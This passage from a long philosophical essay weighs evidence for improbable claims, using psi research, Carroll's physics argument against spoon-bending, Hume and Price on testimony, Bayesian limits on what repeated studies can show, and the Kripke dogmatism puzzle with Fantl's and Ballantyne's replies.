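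Reber and Alcock concluded that psi cannot be true whatever the experiments find. That conclusion requires a prior probability of exactly zero. Under Cromwell's rule, only logical impossibilities should have a prior of zero, and the idea of a mind moving a spoon is not self-contradictory. They also wrote that examining the data "has no role in the kinds of criticism we were mounting". This would be true of a more modest argument that psi has a very low prior, which can be made without data from psi experiments.

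Reber and Alcock also relied on data when it suited them. In 2011 the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition, eight of which gave statistically significant results. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture before a computer randomly selected the curtain. Reber and Alcock wrote that attempts to replicate Bem's experiments "almost uniformly failed". Bryan Williams (2019), in *Reassessing the "Impossible"*, replied that 69 independent replications, taken together, gave a result that chance alone would produce about once in 83,000 tries. More recent evidence favours the sceptics. In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a replication of the first experiment, run at several laboratories with the analysis fixed in advance. Participants chose correctly 49.89% of the time, against 50% for pure guessing and Bem's original 53%.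 This result is a better reason to doubt Bem's findings than anything in Reber and Alcock's essay, and the researchers could get it only by collecting data.

### Four principles of physics

Reber and Alcock gave four grounds for calling psi impossible. Nobody has found a causal mechanism for it. Precognition would reverse time's arrow, the order in which causes come before effects. Psi would break the laws of thermodynamics, which forbid creating energy from nothing. And telepathy supposedly works equally well at any distance, although by the inverse square law a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Bryan Williams answered these points one by one, as did George Williams (2019), in *Should We Accept Arguments from Skeptics to Ignore the Psi Data?*

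The lack of a known mechanism is the weakest reason for dismissing evidence of psi. George Williams points out that Reber and Alcock themselves mention Newton's law of gravity, which lacked a mechanism until Einstein's general relativity. Physicists were right to use the law in the meantime. Bryan Williams adds that parapsychologists have proposed theories with testable hypotheses. Without a mechanism, physics gives no reason to expect psi, but it doesn't follow that physics rules it out.

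Bryan Williams notes that many equations of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and that physicists have held at least three conferences on backward causation. George Williams cites the physicist David Bohm, who suggested that people might sense the present probabilities of future events, so that nothing would have to travel back in time. Backward causation may well be an open question in physics, but Bohm's suggestion would not explain success in Bem's curtain experiment. If the computer really chooses at random, each curtain has a probability of one half when the participant decides, so sensing those probabilities would not help.

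The argument from thermodynamics assumes that psi involves a transfer of energy, and both replies deny this. Bryan Williams cites studies of remote viewing, in which participants try to describe places or objects they cannot see. They reportedly did as well inside an electrically shielded cage, or in a submersible several hundred metres down, as anywhere else. He takes this as evidence that no ordinary signal is involved. But a sceptic would expect the same pattern, because shielding would also make no difference if the scores came from flaws in the procedure.

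Both authors' accounts of long-distance telepathy appeal to quantum entanglement, a link between particles that keeps their measured properties correlated however far apart they are. George Williams accepts that entanglement, as most physicists understand it, cannot carry energy or information, but he suggests that telepathy may need only correlations. This is hard to reconcile with telepathy experiments, in which a sender typically looks at a randomly chosen picture and a receiver elsewhere tries to pick it out from several. If receivers really beat chance, the sender could choose the pictures deliberately and use them as a code to send messages, however slowly. Entanglement does not permit this, because nothing done to one particle changes the statistics of measurements on the other, taken alone.

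The four grounds provide some evidence against psi, but even together they don't show that it is impossible. Cardeña cites five older surveys in which between 3% and 14% of scientists called psi impossible. These results are a fair reply to the claim that science as a whole has ruled psi out. But we can infer little from them about how likely scientists think psi is, since a person can decline to call something impossible and still put the odds at a billion to one against it.

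### Why physicists doubt spoon-bending

Sean Carroll gives roughly those odds. George Williams notes that Carroll is the only physicist Reber and Alcock cite who explicitly argues that psi conflicts with known science. Carroll's argument in *Telekinesis and Quantum Field Theory* (2008) is narrower than theirs and much stronger. It concerns the claim that a person can bend a spoon by thought, and it has three steps.

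Physicists know that a spoon contains electrons, photons, two kinds of quark, and the gluons that hold the quarks together. An unknown particle could affect the spoon only if it interacted with these; otherwise it would pass straight through. According to quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, the more strongly a particle interacts with them, the more easily experimenters can create it. Any particle that was light enough and interacted strongly enough to affect a spoon would have turned up in experiments long ago.

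Second, moving matter takes a force, and only gravity and electromagnetism act over distances longer than an atom. An electromagnetic field strong enough to bend a spoon would be very easy to detect. Gravity is far too weak to bend one. Carroll remarks that carrying a bowling ball past the spoon would have more effect than anything happening in a brain.

Third, any undiscovered force would have to be weaker still. Experimenters have searched for new forces over a wide range of distances, and at about a metre their results limit any such force to roughly a billionth of the strength of gravity. A five-kilogram head attracts a 50-gram spoon one metre away with a gravitational force of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, so a new force could add at most about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ newtons. If bending the spoon takes ten newtons, the new force is too weak by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁰.

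In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Carroll argues that modern quantum field theories specify the energies and interaction strengths at which they apply. Once experimenters have tested a theory within that domain, physicists can trust it there, even if it fails at energies nobody has reached. Newton's law of gravity, an older example, breaks down when very high precision is required, but nobody would ask for a new test of it before predicting the path of a new asteroid.

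Carroll admits that telepathy is a little less clear-cut, because scientists understand brains less well than spoons, but he answers that electrons in a brain obey the same laws as electrons in a block of granite. George Williams objects that Carroll wrote about bending spoons, whereas Cardeña's review covers small statistical effects. Williams also mentions a conjecture by the physicist Henry Stapp that intentions might slightly bias the probabilities of quantum events. This would need no new force, but it would change the rule physicists use to calculate probabilities in all their quantum experiments. It therefore conflicts with tested physics too, unless the rule fails only where minds are involved.

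George Williams also finds Carroll's confidence inconsistent, because Carroll wrote in 2019 that physicists don't understand quantum mechanics. But Carroll was writing about what the theory means, in particular what happens during a measurement. Physicists who disagree completely about that can still predict the same instrument readings.

A better objection is that Carroll exaggerates how much physics would fall. He has written that nonphysical mental causation would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) questions this, suggesting that physicists would be startled to hear that such causation would overthrow, for example, the spin-statistics theorem, a standard result about how to treat different kinds of particle. A law could fail inside brains and hold everywhere else. This would still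 be an astonishing discovery, but it is less improbable than all of physics being wrong at once.

Carroll puts the probability of any psi effect at substantially less than one in a billion. That estimate has to allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument has a serious gap, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that psi is real given such a gap, then the probability of psi is at least 1 in 10 million, more than a hundred times Carroll's figure. People's arguments go wrong more often than one time in a billion, so a prior that low is hard to defend even when the physics is this good.

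### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, published in 1748, gave the classic account of how to weigh a report against everything that makes it improbable. When someone tells him they saw a dead man restored to life, he asks which is more probable: that this person is deceiving or deceived, or that the event happened. He believes the report only if its being false would be the greater miracle. In modern terms, he compares

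P(event) × P(report if it happened) with P(no event) × P(report if it didn't)

and believes the report if the first product is larger. When the event is very improbable and a witness would be sure to report it, the test becomes simpler. The event has to be more probable than a false report of it.

Someone can apply this test properly and still be wrong. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", because only very strong testimony should establish something so unlike what the prince had experienced. He adds that frost did not contradict the prince's experience, since the prince knew nothing of cold climates. The prince was extrapolating from warm weather to cold. Carroll's argument is meant to avoid that mistake, because spoons at room temperature fall within the domain physicists have tested.

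George Williams argues that critics of psi misuse Hume, who was writing about religious testimony from distant times and places, not controlled experiments. He is right that a good laboratory makes false reports much rarer. But we still have to compare the chance that a report is false with the chance that the event happened, whether the report comes from a laboratory or a traveller, even though the probabilities differ.

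Richard Price, the minister and philosopher who edited Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay on probability, raised a deeper objection in 1767. We routinely and rightly believe reports of extremely improbable events. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win a large lottery, yet we believe a newspaper when it prints the winning number, even if newspapers make mistakes far more often than that ticket would win.

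A lottery example supports Price. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 wrong numbers. The newspaper reports that ticket 571,204 won. The prior odds that this ticket won are 1 to 999,999. The chance of this report was 99% if the ticket won, and 1% divided by 999,999 if it lost. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 that the ticket won.

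Now suppose misprints never happen, but there is a 1% chance that the owner of ticket 571,204 has bribed the printer to name that ticket if it loses. The report now has a likelihood ratio of 100, so the odds that the ticket won are only about 1 to 10,000. The ticket is no less likely to win than before, but an error can now produce only this report.

Price therefore shows that a low prior alone does not justify disbelief. The reader also needs to know how probable this particular report would be if it were false. Price does not show that a positive psi experiment deserves the same trust as the lottery result. Most such experiments only test whether scores are above chance, and bias and fraud both tend to push scores up, as a bribe favours one ticket.

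Cardeña has since contrasted the reception of psi with that of the Higgs boson, which physicists accept even though it appears in only about one in a billion collisions. But a rare event can still be plausible. Established theory had predicted the boson, so its existence had a high prior probability. Two separate detectors also found it at the same mass, so an error would have had to produce the same wrong value in both.

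For the same reason, a sweeping theory could contain very strong evidence. If the stranger's manuscript predicted a quantity to eight decimal places and experimenters then measured that value, a guess would have had about a one in a hundred million chance of being right. A formula that reproduces an already known value is much weaker evidence, because its author could have adjusted it until it fitted.

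### A ceiling on what one result can show

The case of the bribed printer can be made general. Let e be the probability that a method gives a positive result when the claim is false, whether through chance, bias, error or fraud. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is

P(positive if true) ÷ P(positive if false) = P(positive if true) ÷ e ≤ 1/e

because no probability exceeds 1. A method that gives false positives 1% of the time can therefore never raise the odds of a claim by more than a factor of 100 in a single use. If the prior odds are one in a billion, the posterior odds cannot be better than one in ten million. The table shows the best possible odds after one positive result.

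| Prior odds | e = 10% | e = 1% | e = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 10,000 | even |
| 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 100 million | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 1,000 |

The astronomer Carl Sagan made famous the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In exact terms, evidence brings a claim to even odds only if its likelihood ratio is as large as the prior odds against the claim. If those odds are a billion to one, the method that produced the evidence must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a false positive.

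The slogan does not call for special rules. Reber and Alcock reject the view that parapsychologists should face the same standard as other scientists, and George Williams asks how science can progress if critics may change the standard whenever they like. Critics can keep the same standard and still judge the claims differently. The same experiment, with the same likelihood ratio, can make an ordinary psychological claim probable and leave psi very improbable, because psi was much less probable before the experiment. Bryan Williams observes that many psi effects are about as large as those in mainstream psychology, citing an average effect size of 0.14 for one group of telepathy experiments and 0.21 for a century of social psychology. This is a good reply to the objection that psi effects are too small to notice, but it doesn't make psi as credible as the findings of mainstream psychology.

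A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. It can be much smaller than e, the probability of the evidence if the theory is false, because e also includes the possibility of bias. The combined p-value for the 69 replications of Bem's work was 0.000012. If chance were the only alternative explanation, the likelihood ratio could be as high as about 83,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that bias would produce such a result, e is slightly over 1%, and the likelihood ratio can be at most about 100. Once a p-value is well below the probability of bias, lowering it further barely raises that limit.

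Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing statistical models, need similar care. Bryan Williams reports that two teams reanalysed experiments on extrasensory perception and found factors of 330 and more than 14,000 in favour of an effect. For a reader with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the larger factor would make psi probable, at 14 to 1. With Carroll's prior, the odds would still be about 1 to 71,000. If the models' alternative to psi was that everyone was guessing, neither factor allows for bias, so both readers should also apply the ceiling.

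A person can therefore defend the position that the data cannot move them far, if they have good reasons for a low prior and a realistic estimate of e, the rate at which this type of experiment gives false positives. It is much harder to defend the claim that the data are irrelevant, partly because estimating e requires looking at how researchers ran the experiments, including who could see the targets, how the computer randomised them, and whether the analysis was fixed in advance. Reber and Alcock said that positive results must come from flawed methods or fraud, but, as Bryan Williams complains, they didn't identify the flaws. Alcock had urged people to focus on the data in an earlier book chapter.

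### When repeating the study helps

If studies were independent, their ceilings would multiply. Five positive results with an e of 1% could then turn odds of one in a billion into 10 to 1 in favour.

Studies often share sources of error, however. Let c be the probability of a common flaw that would make every study positive even if the claim is false, and suppose the studies are otherwise independent. The probability that k studies all give false positives is then

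c + (1 − c) × eᵏ

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/c. If c is 0.1% and e is 1%, the ratio is at most about 900 for two studies and 1,000 for a thousand. Starting from odds of one in a billion, even a thousand positive results out of a thousand could not raise the odds above one in a million.

Studies from different laboratories can be wrong for the same reasons without any fraud. Researchers who have never met can use the same faulty design, stop collecting data when the results look good, or leave failures unpublished. George Williams argues that sceptics would have to believe in a vast conspiracy to explain away more than 1,000 studies from different laboratories, but that would be true only if fraud were the only possible explanation. Bem gave other laboratories his software so that they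 could repeat his experiments easily, which encouraged replication but would also have passed on any fault in the software.

The best way to raise the ceiling is to make c smaller. A positive result from a new design, with different software and a sceptical experimenter, is stronger evidence than ten more results from the old design. Researchers can reduce selective reporting by publishing their analysis plans beforehand and reporting every study. They also have to count the failures, each of which has a likelihood ratio below 1 if the claimed effect is large enough for the study to detect.

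### Quantum coherence in photosynthesis

George Williams, drawing on a book by Johnjoe McFadden and Jim Al-Khalili, describes a case in which experts laughed at a real effect. Researchers at Berkeley reported signs of quantum coherence in photosynthesis, meaning that energy captured from light spreads over several molecules in a wave-like way. Physicists at MIT laughed at the reports because they expected the warm, noisy interior of a living thing to destroy coherence almost at once. They sent a colleague to investigate, and he concluded that the reports were accurate. According to Williams, coherence turned out to be key to moving energy through the leaf.

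Whether quantum coherence matters for energy transfer in photosynthesis is not settled. The well-known Berkeley experiment of 2007 used a light-harvesting complex from bacteria, cooled to about −196 °C. Its main evidence was oscillations that lasted surprisingly long after a laser pulse. Later researchers confirmed that such oscillations occur but disputed their cause. In a 2020 review, Jianshu Cao and colleagues attributed the long-lived ones mainly to molecular vibrations and concluded that coherence between electronic states is too brief to matter for energy transfer.

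The MIT physicists were still wrong to find the report ridiculous, because no tested law ruled it out. Quantum mechanics permits coherence in warm molecules, so the only question was how long it lasts. Their doubts rested on an estimate for a complicated system that few people had measured. Prior odds of 1 to 50 might have been fair, and at those odds a single result with a 1% chance (e) of appearing if the claim were false could make the claim twice as likely to be true as false. But if vibrations would produce similar oscillations one time in five, e is at least 20%, and the result can multiply the odds by at most 5, which makes them no better than 1 to 10. Specialists had to study the signal in detail to find out whether vibrations would do this.

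Spoon-bending contradicts measurements of forces on ordinary matter at ordinary distances, whereas coherence in photosynthesis contradicted a rough expectation. A theory meant to replace relativity and quantum mechanics could conflict with either measurements or expectations. If the stranger's manuscript implies planetary motions that differ from those astronomers observe, the physicist can consider it as unlikely as spoon-bending. If it changes physics only at energies far beyond any experiment, tested physics counts much less against it, and her prior should depend mostly on how often similar theories have succeeded.

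## If you know a theory is false, may you ignore the arguments for it?

Suppose the covering note says that Mercury moves differently from what astronomers have observed. The physicist may then say that she knows the theory is false, which is a stronger claim than calling it improbable. Someone who gives a theory one chance in a thousand should still raise that estimate when good evidence for it arrives. But someone who knows the theory is false seems to know already that any such evidence is misleading, so it is hard to see why they should look at it.

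### Kripke's puzzle

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented this line of thought in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, as a puzzle about what knowledge permits. Gilbert Harman published the best-known version in 1973, and Beddor quotes it in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*. Let p be anything I know, such as "this theory is false".

1. I know that p is true.
2. Any evidence against p is evidence against something true, so I know that it is misleading.
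3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I may disregard any future evidence against p.

Misleading evidence here means evidence that points towards something false, even if the evidence is genuine. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl gives the example of a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The prints would make most people doubt the murderer's guilt, but the murderer remembers the killing and knows that they point to the wrong person.

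Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, imagines knowing that his bike is chained to the fence in his backyard. By this argument he could ignore a neighbour who tells him there is no bike there, and then the police when they ring to say they have found it on the outskirts of town. Sceptics can argue from this that nobody knows anything, because knowledge would allow people to ignore evidence and nothing could allow that. Baumann (2013), in *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, replies that knowledge never allows anyone to ignore evidence.

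Harman's answer was that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once Borges hears the neighbour's report, he no longer knows where his bike is, so he no longer knows that the report is misleading, and step 3 doesn't apply to it. Beddor explains this with credences. Suppose knowing something requires a credence of at least 95%, and Borges starts out 96% sure, which is odds of 24 to 1. If the neighbour is twelve times as likely to report the bike missing when it is missing as when it isn't, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%, which is too low for knowledge.

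This answer has a problem with weak evidence. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, describes an objection by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. If a piece of evidence should lower my credence in p only from 99% to 98%, I still know p afterwards, so by step 2 I still know that the evidence is misleading. Then by step 3 I should disregard it, even though I ought to have lowered my credence.

### Deciding in advance not to look

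Kripke had a different complaint, which matters more for theories that people dismiss unread. His puzzle was about deciding in advance to avoid evidence. Evidence can destroy my knowledge only after I receive it, so while I still have the knowledge, I could arrange never to receive any. Kripke compares this to someone who knows that a gunman is waiting outside and sensibly resolves not to open the door. If I know that a book can only lead me into error, it seems just as sensible to resolve not to open the book. A physicist who deletes the stranger's email for this reason will never lose her knowledge in the way Harman describes, because she will never read the manuscript that might have changed her mind.

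Simpson blocks both versions of the puzzle by rejecting step 2. In his example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she would have no good reason to call that report misleading. So she knows that she has an exam without knowing that all evidence against it would be misleading.

The difficulty is that the second claim seems to follow trivially from the first. Simpson replies that an inference doesn't pass on knowledge when a person has reason to doubt its conclusion, and that Elena has such a reason because she is aware of what her friend might say. A critic could ask why this awareness doesn't also threaten her knowledge of the exam. Still, Simpson's view fits the way careful people treat particular pieces of evidence. Someone who has studied the research on climate change can reject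 flimsy testimony from oil executives without claiming that no evidence could change their own mind.

Beddor rejects a hidden assumption in Kripke's version, rather than step 2. The assumption is that it is rational to intend whatever I know will turn out well. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so you can't rationally intend to drink. Similarly, I know now that it would be irrational to ignore strong evidence once I had it, so I can't rationally intend to ignore it.

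The remaining option is to avoid getting the evidence at all. Beddor applies a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value if you will respond to the evidence rationally. In Beddor's example, you are 96% sure that your flight leaves from gate G30, the only alternative is A20, and an airport monitor is right 99% of the time. Going to the right gate is worth +10 and going to the wrong one is worth −10.

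Going straight to G30: 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 9.2

Following the monitor: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

You should look, even if 96% is enough for knowledge.

In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) solves the puzzle without relying on probabilities. On his reconstruction, the argument for not looking at the evidence depends on the rule that one should choose an option if it is sure to be at least as good as the alternative and might be better. If I already believe the truth about p, evidence can't improve my belief and might spoil it, so by this rule I shouldn't look. Salow replaces it with the rule that one should choose whichever option would be better if the two had different results.

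He gives the example of a suitcase that feels as if it weighs about 15 kg, so you reasonably believe it weighs less than 18. Suppose you could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5. If it doesn't, you keep your belief. If it does, your first estimate was so far off that the suitcase may well weigh over 18 kg too, and giving up the belief may be no loss. The same thing happens in the airport example, where the chance that you have the wrong gate is only 4% before you look at the monitor, but about 80% if it shows A20.

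These solutions don't oblige the physicist to read 200 pages. Good's theorem assumes that getting the evidence uses up nothing of value, and reading would use up her time. Beddor also accepts that avoiding evidence can be reasonable for people who expect to respond to it badly, such as someone who knows they tend to believe too much of what they read on BuzzFeed. A lay reader who is easily impressed by equations could give the same excuse. But the physicist can't defend deleting the email by saying that she already knows the theory is false and that reading could only mislead her.

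### A proof that 1 = 0

Suppose she does read the manuscript, finds every step convincing and can't discover a mistake. It may seem that she no longer knows the theory is false. Fantl argues that knowledge can often survive this, and uses trick proofs that 1 equals 0 as an uncontroversial example. Here is a familiar one. Let a and b both equal 1. Then:

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)

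a + b = b

The last line is 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 1 = 0. The mistake is in the final step, which divides both sides by a − b, and a − b is zero. Many people can follow the algebra without noticing this and still know that 1 isn't 0.

Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person if they have spent time on it, find each step compelling and have at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. Zeno's arguments that nothing can move are like this for many people, yet they know that things move. On contested questions, though, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who couldn't refute the other side's reasons should suspend judgement.

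Fantl argues against this view. Suppose someone knows a controversial claim in a field they have no training in, such as that vaccines don't cause autism. They should expect that a clever opponent could produce an argument they can't find a flaw in, because clever people on the other side are trying to produce one and will use methods the person can't assess. If they know the claim despite expecting this, they learn little from meeting such an argument, and will often still know the claim afterwards.

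This is compatible with Harman's answer, because the neighbour's report about the bike is a surprise. Fantl accepts that surprising evidence can destroy knowledge, and that someone who barely knows something may lose that knowledge even to an argument they expected.

Fantl also draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who pointed out in 2005 that when someone can't find a flaw in an argument, that failure needs explaining. The argument may be sound, or they may not be good enough to see what is wrong with it. If their limitations are the better explanation, they should keep their belief. Fantl borrows Hume's terms to ask whether it would be a greater miracle for a well-supported belief to be wrong or for someone clever to have fooled him, and he says that clever people fool him all the time.

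But if people are so easily fooled, the arguments for their own side may have fooled them too. Fantl replies that a person has more to go on than the fact that the case for their view seems strong. They also have the evidence itself, which can outweigh an argument they can't answer. This reply works for someone who really has such evidence and has judged it well.

### When it helps to be an amateur

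Fantl argues, by analogy with coin tosses, that a lack of expertise can protect knowledge. One toss that lands heads is hardly evidence that a coin favours heads, because a fair coin lands heads half the time, but a thousand heads in a row is overwhelming evidence, because a fair coin would almost never do that. Similarly, a reader's failure to find a flaw in an argument is good evidence that the argument is sound only if the reader would probably have found a flaw in an unsound one.

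Suppose the specialist and the lay reader from the earlier example both start out 96% sure that the theory is false, and knowledge again requires 95%. Failing to find an error had a likelihood ratio in the theory's favour of about 10 for the specialist and 1.05 for the lay reader. When the specialist finds nothing wrong, the odds that the theory is false fall from 24:1 to 2.4:1, a probability of about 71%, so the specialist no longer knows that it is false. The lay reader also finds nothing wrong but is still 95.8% sure, and so keeps that knowledge only because they are too bad at checking for their failure to find an error to be much evidence.

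The lay reader's awareness of this weakness is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is on a question. Fantl adds the condition that the lay reader's original knowledge must rest on a kind of evidence they can assess. Being bad at mathematics keeps a mathematical argument from counting for much against whatever other grounds they have for believing relativity, but it doesn't show that relativity is right.

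Fantl applies this to psychic phenomena, arguing that people who can't evaluate the statistical case for them may still know they don't exist. This defence would not help Reber and Alcock much. As psychologists, they have the training to assess the experiments they refused to examine, so if they looked and found no flaw, that would be significant evidence for psychic phenomena.

Fantl also warns that finding a flaw can mean little, because people tend to see flaws in arguments they dislike, including sound ones. If a lay reader thinks they see a mistake in 60% of false theories and 50% of true ones, then their reporting a mistake has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, which should barely lower anyone's credence in the theory. Someone who can't check a theory learns little from reading it, whether they end up impressed or scornful.

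An author can make a theory harder to dismiss by teaching readers how to judge it. Fantl recommends presenting the other side's case fully because this trains readers in the skills they need. If an author honestly teaches the relevant mathematics and explains what physicists would say against the theory, a reader's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. But a lay reader may not be able to tell whether the author has taught them well.

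### Ballantyne's objections

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne challenged these claims in a 2024 symposium on the book. He accepts that people can keep their knowledge when they meet an argument they can't fault. A non-specialist may find no mistake in a tobacco-funded paper denying that smoking causes cancer and still know that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks they keep this knowledge because they know what most experts think and who paid for the paper, not because they are amateurs.

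He imagines an amateur who realizes that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, and that the amateur escapes this only by never having become an expert. That seems a poor reason to stay confident, so perhaps the amateur should become less confident too. Fantl replies that the amateur can instead reason that the argument would look good to them whether or not it was sound, and that, since they know its conclusion is false, an expert could presumably find the mistake.

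I think Fantl is right about this, because the amateur has no evidence that an expert would find the argument flawless. An amateur who learns that experts have tried and failed to find a mistake does have such evidence, and Fantl agrees that the amateur may then no longer know that the theory is false. On the figures above, one specialist's failure to find a flaw should lower a lay reader's confidence that the theory is false from 96% to about 71%, while the reader's own failure lowers it only to 95.8%. Someone who relies on experts to dismiss a theory therefore has to pay attention if the experts change their minds.

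Ballantyne also doubts that an amateur knows the theory is false to begin with. Fantl allows such knowledge to rest on how obvious something feels. Ballantyne objects that this feeling is reliable only if it has been trained by experience of a fair sample of the relevant facts, which an amateur in a specialised subject lacks. Fantl answers that people don't need training in moral philosophy to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. He adds that people have other sources of knowledge too, and know that the Earth goes round the Sun without being astronomers.

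In physics, Ballantyne's doubt seems justified. According to relativity, whether two events happen at the same time can depend on how the observer is moving. That feels absurd, so anyone who rejected theories for feeling absurd would have had to reject relativity too. A lay reader who knows that the stranger's theory is wrong must know it from what physicists have found, which is the kind of support Ballantyne recommends.

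The two also disagree about what an open mind is. Ballantyne suggests that it may be only a willingness to keep thinking about an argument. Fantl thinks it also requires a willingness to lose some confidence in one's own view. He replies that someone who studied Zeno's arguments for a lifetime, but was always certain that things move, would not be open-minded towards them.

### Knowing and only thinking that you know

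Ballantyne's remaining worry is that Fantl's advice applies only to people who know they are right, but someone who merely thinks they know will feel the same. In the early 1980s, a doctor who was sure that stomach acid caused ulcers could have used Fantl's argument to dismiss the case for bacteria. Similarly, if the stranger who wrote the manuscript is convinced that relativity is false, they can treat every objection they can't answer as something a clever physicist would be expected to produce.

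Fantl replies that a true rule can be misapplied. If a dish contains no peanuts, it is safe to serve to someone with a peanut allergy. That rule remains true even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill somebody. He says his book is not a complete guide, since it doesn't tell people when they have knowledge. This is a fair defence of the principle, but the cook can usually read a label, while someone deciding whether to ignore an argument often has no comparable way to check.

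Suppose someone feels that they know 1,000 things, and 990 of them are true. If they ignore every argument against all 1,000, they protect 990 true beliefs and make 10 false ones permanent. Now suppose that experts would find no mistake in the best argument against 9 of the 10 false beliefs, and against 2% of the true ones, or about 20. If experts find no mistake in the best argument against one of the person's beliefs, the chance that the belief is false rises from 1% to about 9 in 29, or 31%. Ignoring arguments therefore does harm in exactly the cases where the feeling of knowing has become much less reliable.

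Borges thinks that a person needs to know that they know before they can rationally treat counterevidence as misleading. He compares a person who lacks this second-order knowledge to someone who disobeys a corrupt police officer without realising the order is unlawful, and so has a good reason to disobey but isn't acting on it. Even knowing that you know may not be enough. In one of his examples, Liz hears on a reliable news channel that the president's plane has crashed. She can dismiss a neighbour who says this is unlikely because crashes are rare. But if the channel itself withdraws the story, she should reconsider, even if the withdrawal is a lie and the plane did crash. Similarly, a physicist who trusts relativity because of certain laboratories' results can't use that trust to dismiss a correction from the same laboratories.

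Others accept Kripke's conclusion. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) argues that if all you want is a true belief about p, and you already have one, you do nothing wrong by ignoring the evidence against it. The paper compares this with airport security, where a guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous can skip the search without doing any harm. It concedes that guards rarely know this without searching, and most people judging a sweeping theory are in the same position.

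The physicist doesn't know that relativity and quantum mechanics are both exactly right, because physicists have no accepted theory that combines them, and many expect at least one of them to need changing somewhere. She does know that any theory contradicting relativity's well-tested predictions is false, but that doesn't rule out a theory that departs from relativity only at untested energies.

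The track record of similar theories doesn't let the physicist know that this one is false either. Most philosophers think that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, even though the chance of losing is 99.9999%. If her only reason for rejecting the manuscript is that about one in a thousand such theories is true, she is in a similar position. She can be nearly certain that the theory is false and decide not to read the manuscript, but she can't use Fantl's argument.

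### Looking harder at what you don't believe

People who examine arguments on both sides rarely examine them equally hard. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found more fault with the study that contradicted its view. Afterwards, both groups said they believed their original view more strongly.

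In a 2008 article on dogmatism and polarisation, Thomas Kelly argued that much of this extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence can be reasonable, even though it looks like bias. A scientist checks an instrument's wiring after a bizarre reading but not after an expected one, and nobody thinks this is a misuse of their time. Someone who examines an unwelcome study closely may find real faults in it or other good explanations of its results, and should then take these into account. Two people who started with different beliefs will find different faults, and can end up disagreeing more even though each has responded sensibly to what they found.

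Suppose there are ten arguments for a theory and ten against it, and each contains a hidden mistake. A careful reading reveals the mistake 80% of the time, and a quick reading 20% of the time. A believer reads the arguments against the theory carefully and the arguments for it quickly, and on average finds eight mistakes in the arguments against and two in the arguments for. A disbeliever does the reverse. All the mistakes they find are real, and both readers now have seemingly strong support for what they already thought.

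They could correct for this if they remembered how they had searched. If sound arguments always survive inspection, surviving a careful reading favours an argument's soundness by a likelihood ratio of 5, while surviving a quick one favours it by only 1.25. The eight friendly arguments that survived the believer's reading have hardly been tested. Kelly's defence is therefore much weaker for people who know that they searched unevenly but count the results as if they had searched evenly.

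The physicist has good reason to check a stranger's equations more closely than a colleague's, since the stranger's are more likely to contain mistakes. This doesn't count the stranger's obscurity twice, as long as she treats a given mistake as seriously as she would in a colleague's paper. The stranger may have spent thirty years checking textbooks this closely and found many real gaps. Before either of them treats the mistakes they have found as evidence for their own side, they could spend an afternoon looking just as hard for mistakes in something they agree with.

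## When is a theory worth reading, and what should be checked first?

A physicist who spends an afternoon checking a stranger's equations loses an afternoon of her own work. That lost time is her best reason for leaving the manuscript unread, and without it she would have almost no excuse.

### When looking is free

By I. J. Good's theorem, which Beddor applied to the airport monitor, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a rational person's decision. To see why, suppose that looking could give various results e. Someone who looks can choose the best act after each result, while someone who doesn't look has to choose one act to cover them all. If EU(a | e) is the expected value of act a after result e, then

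Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

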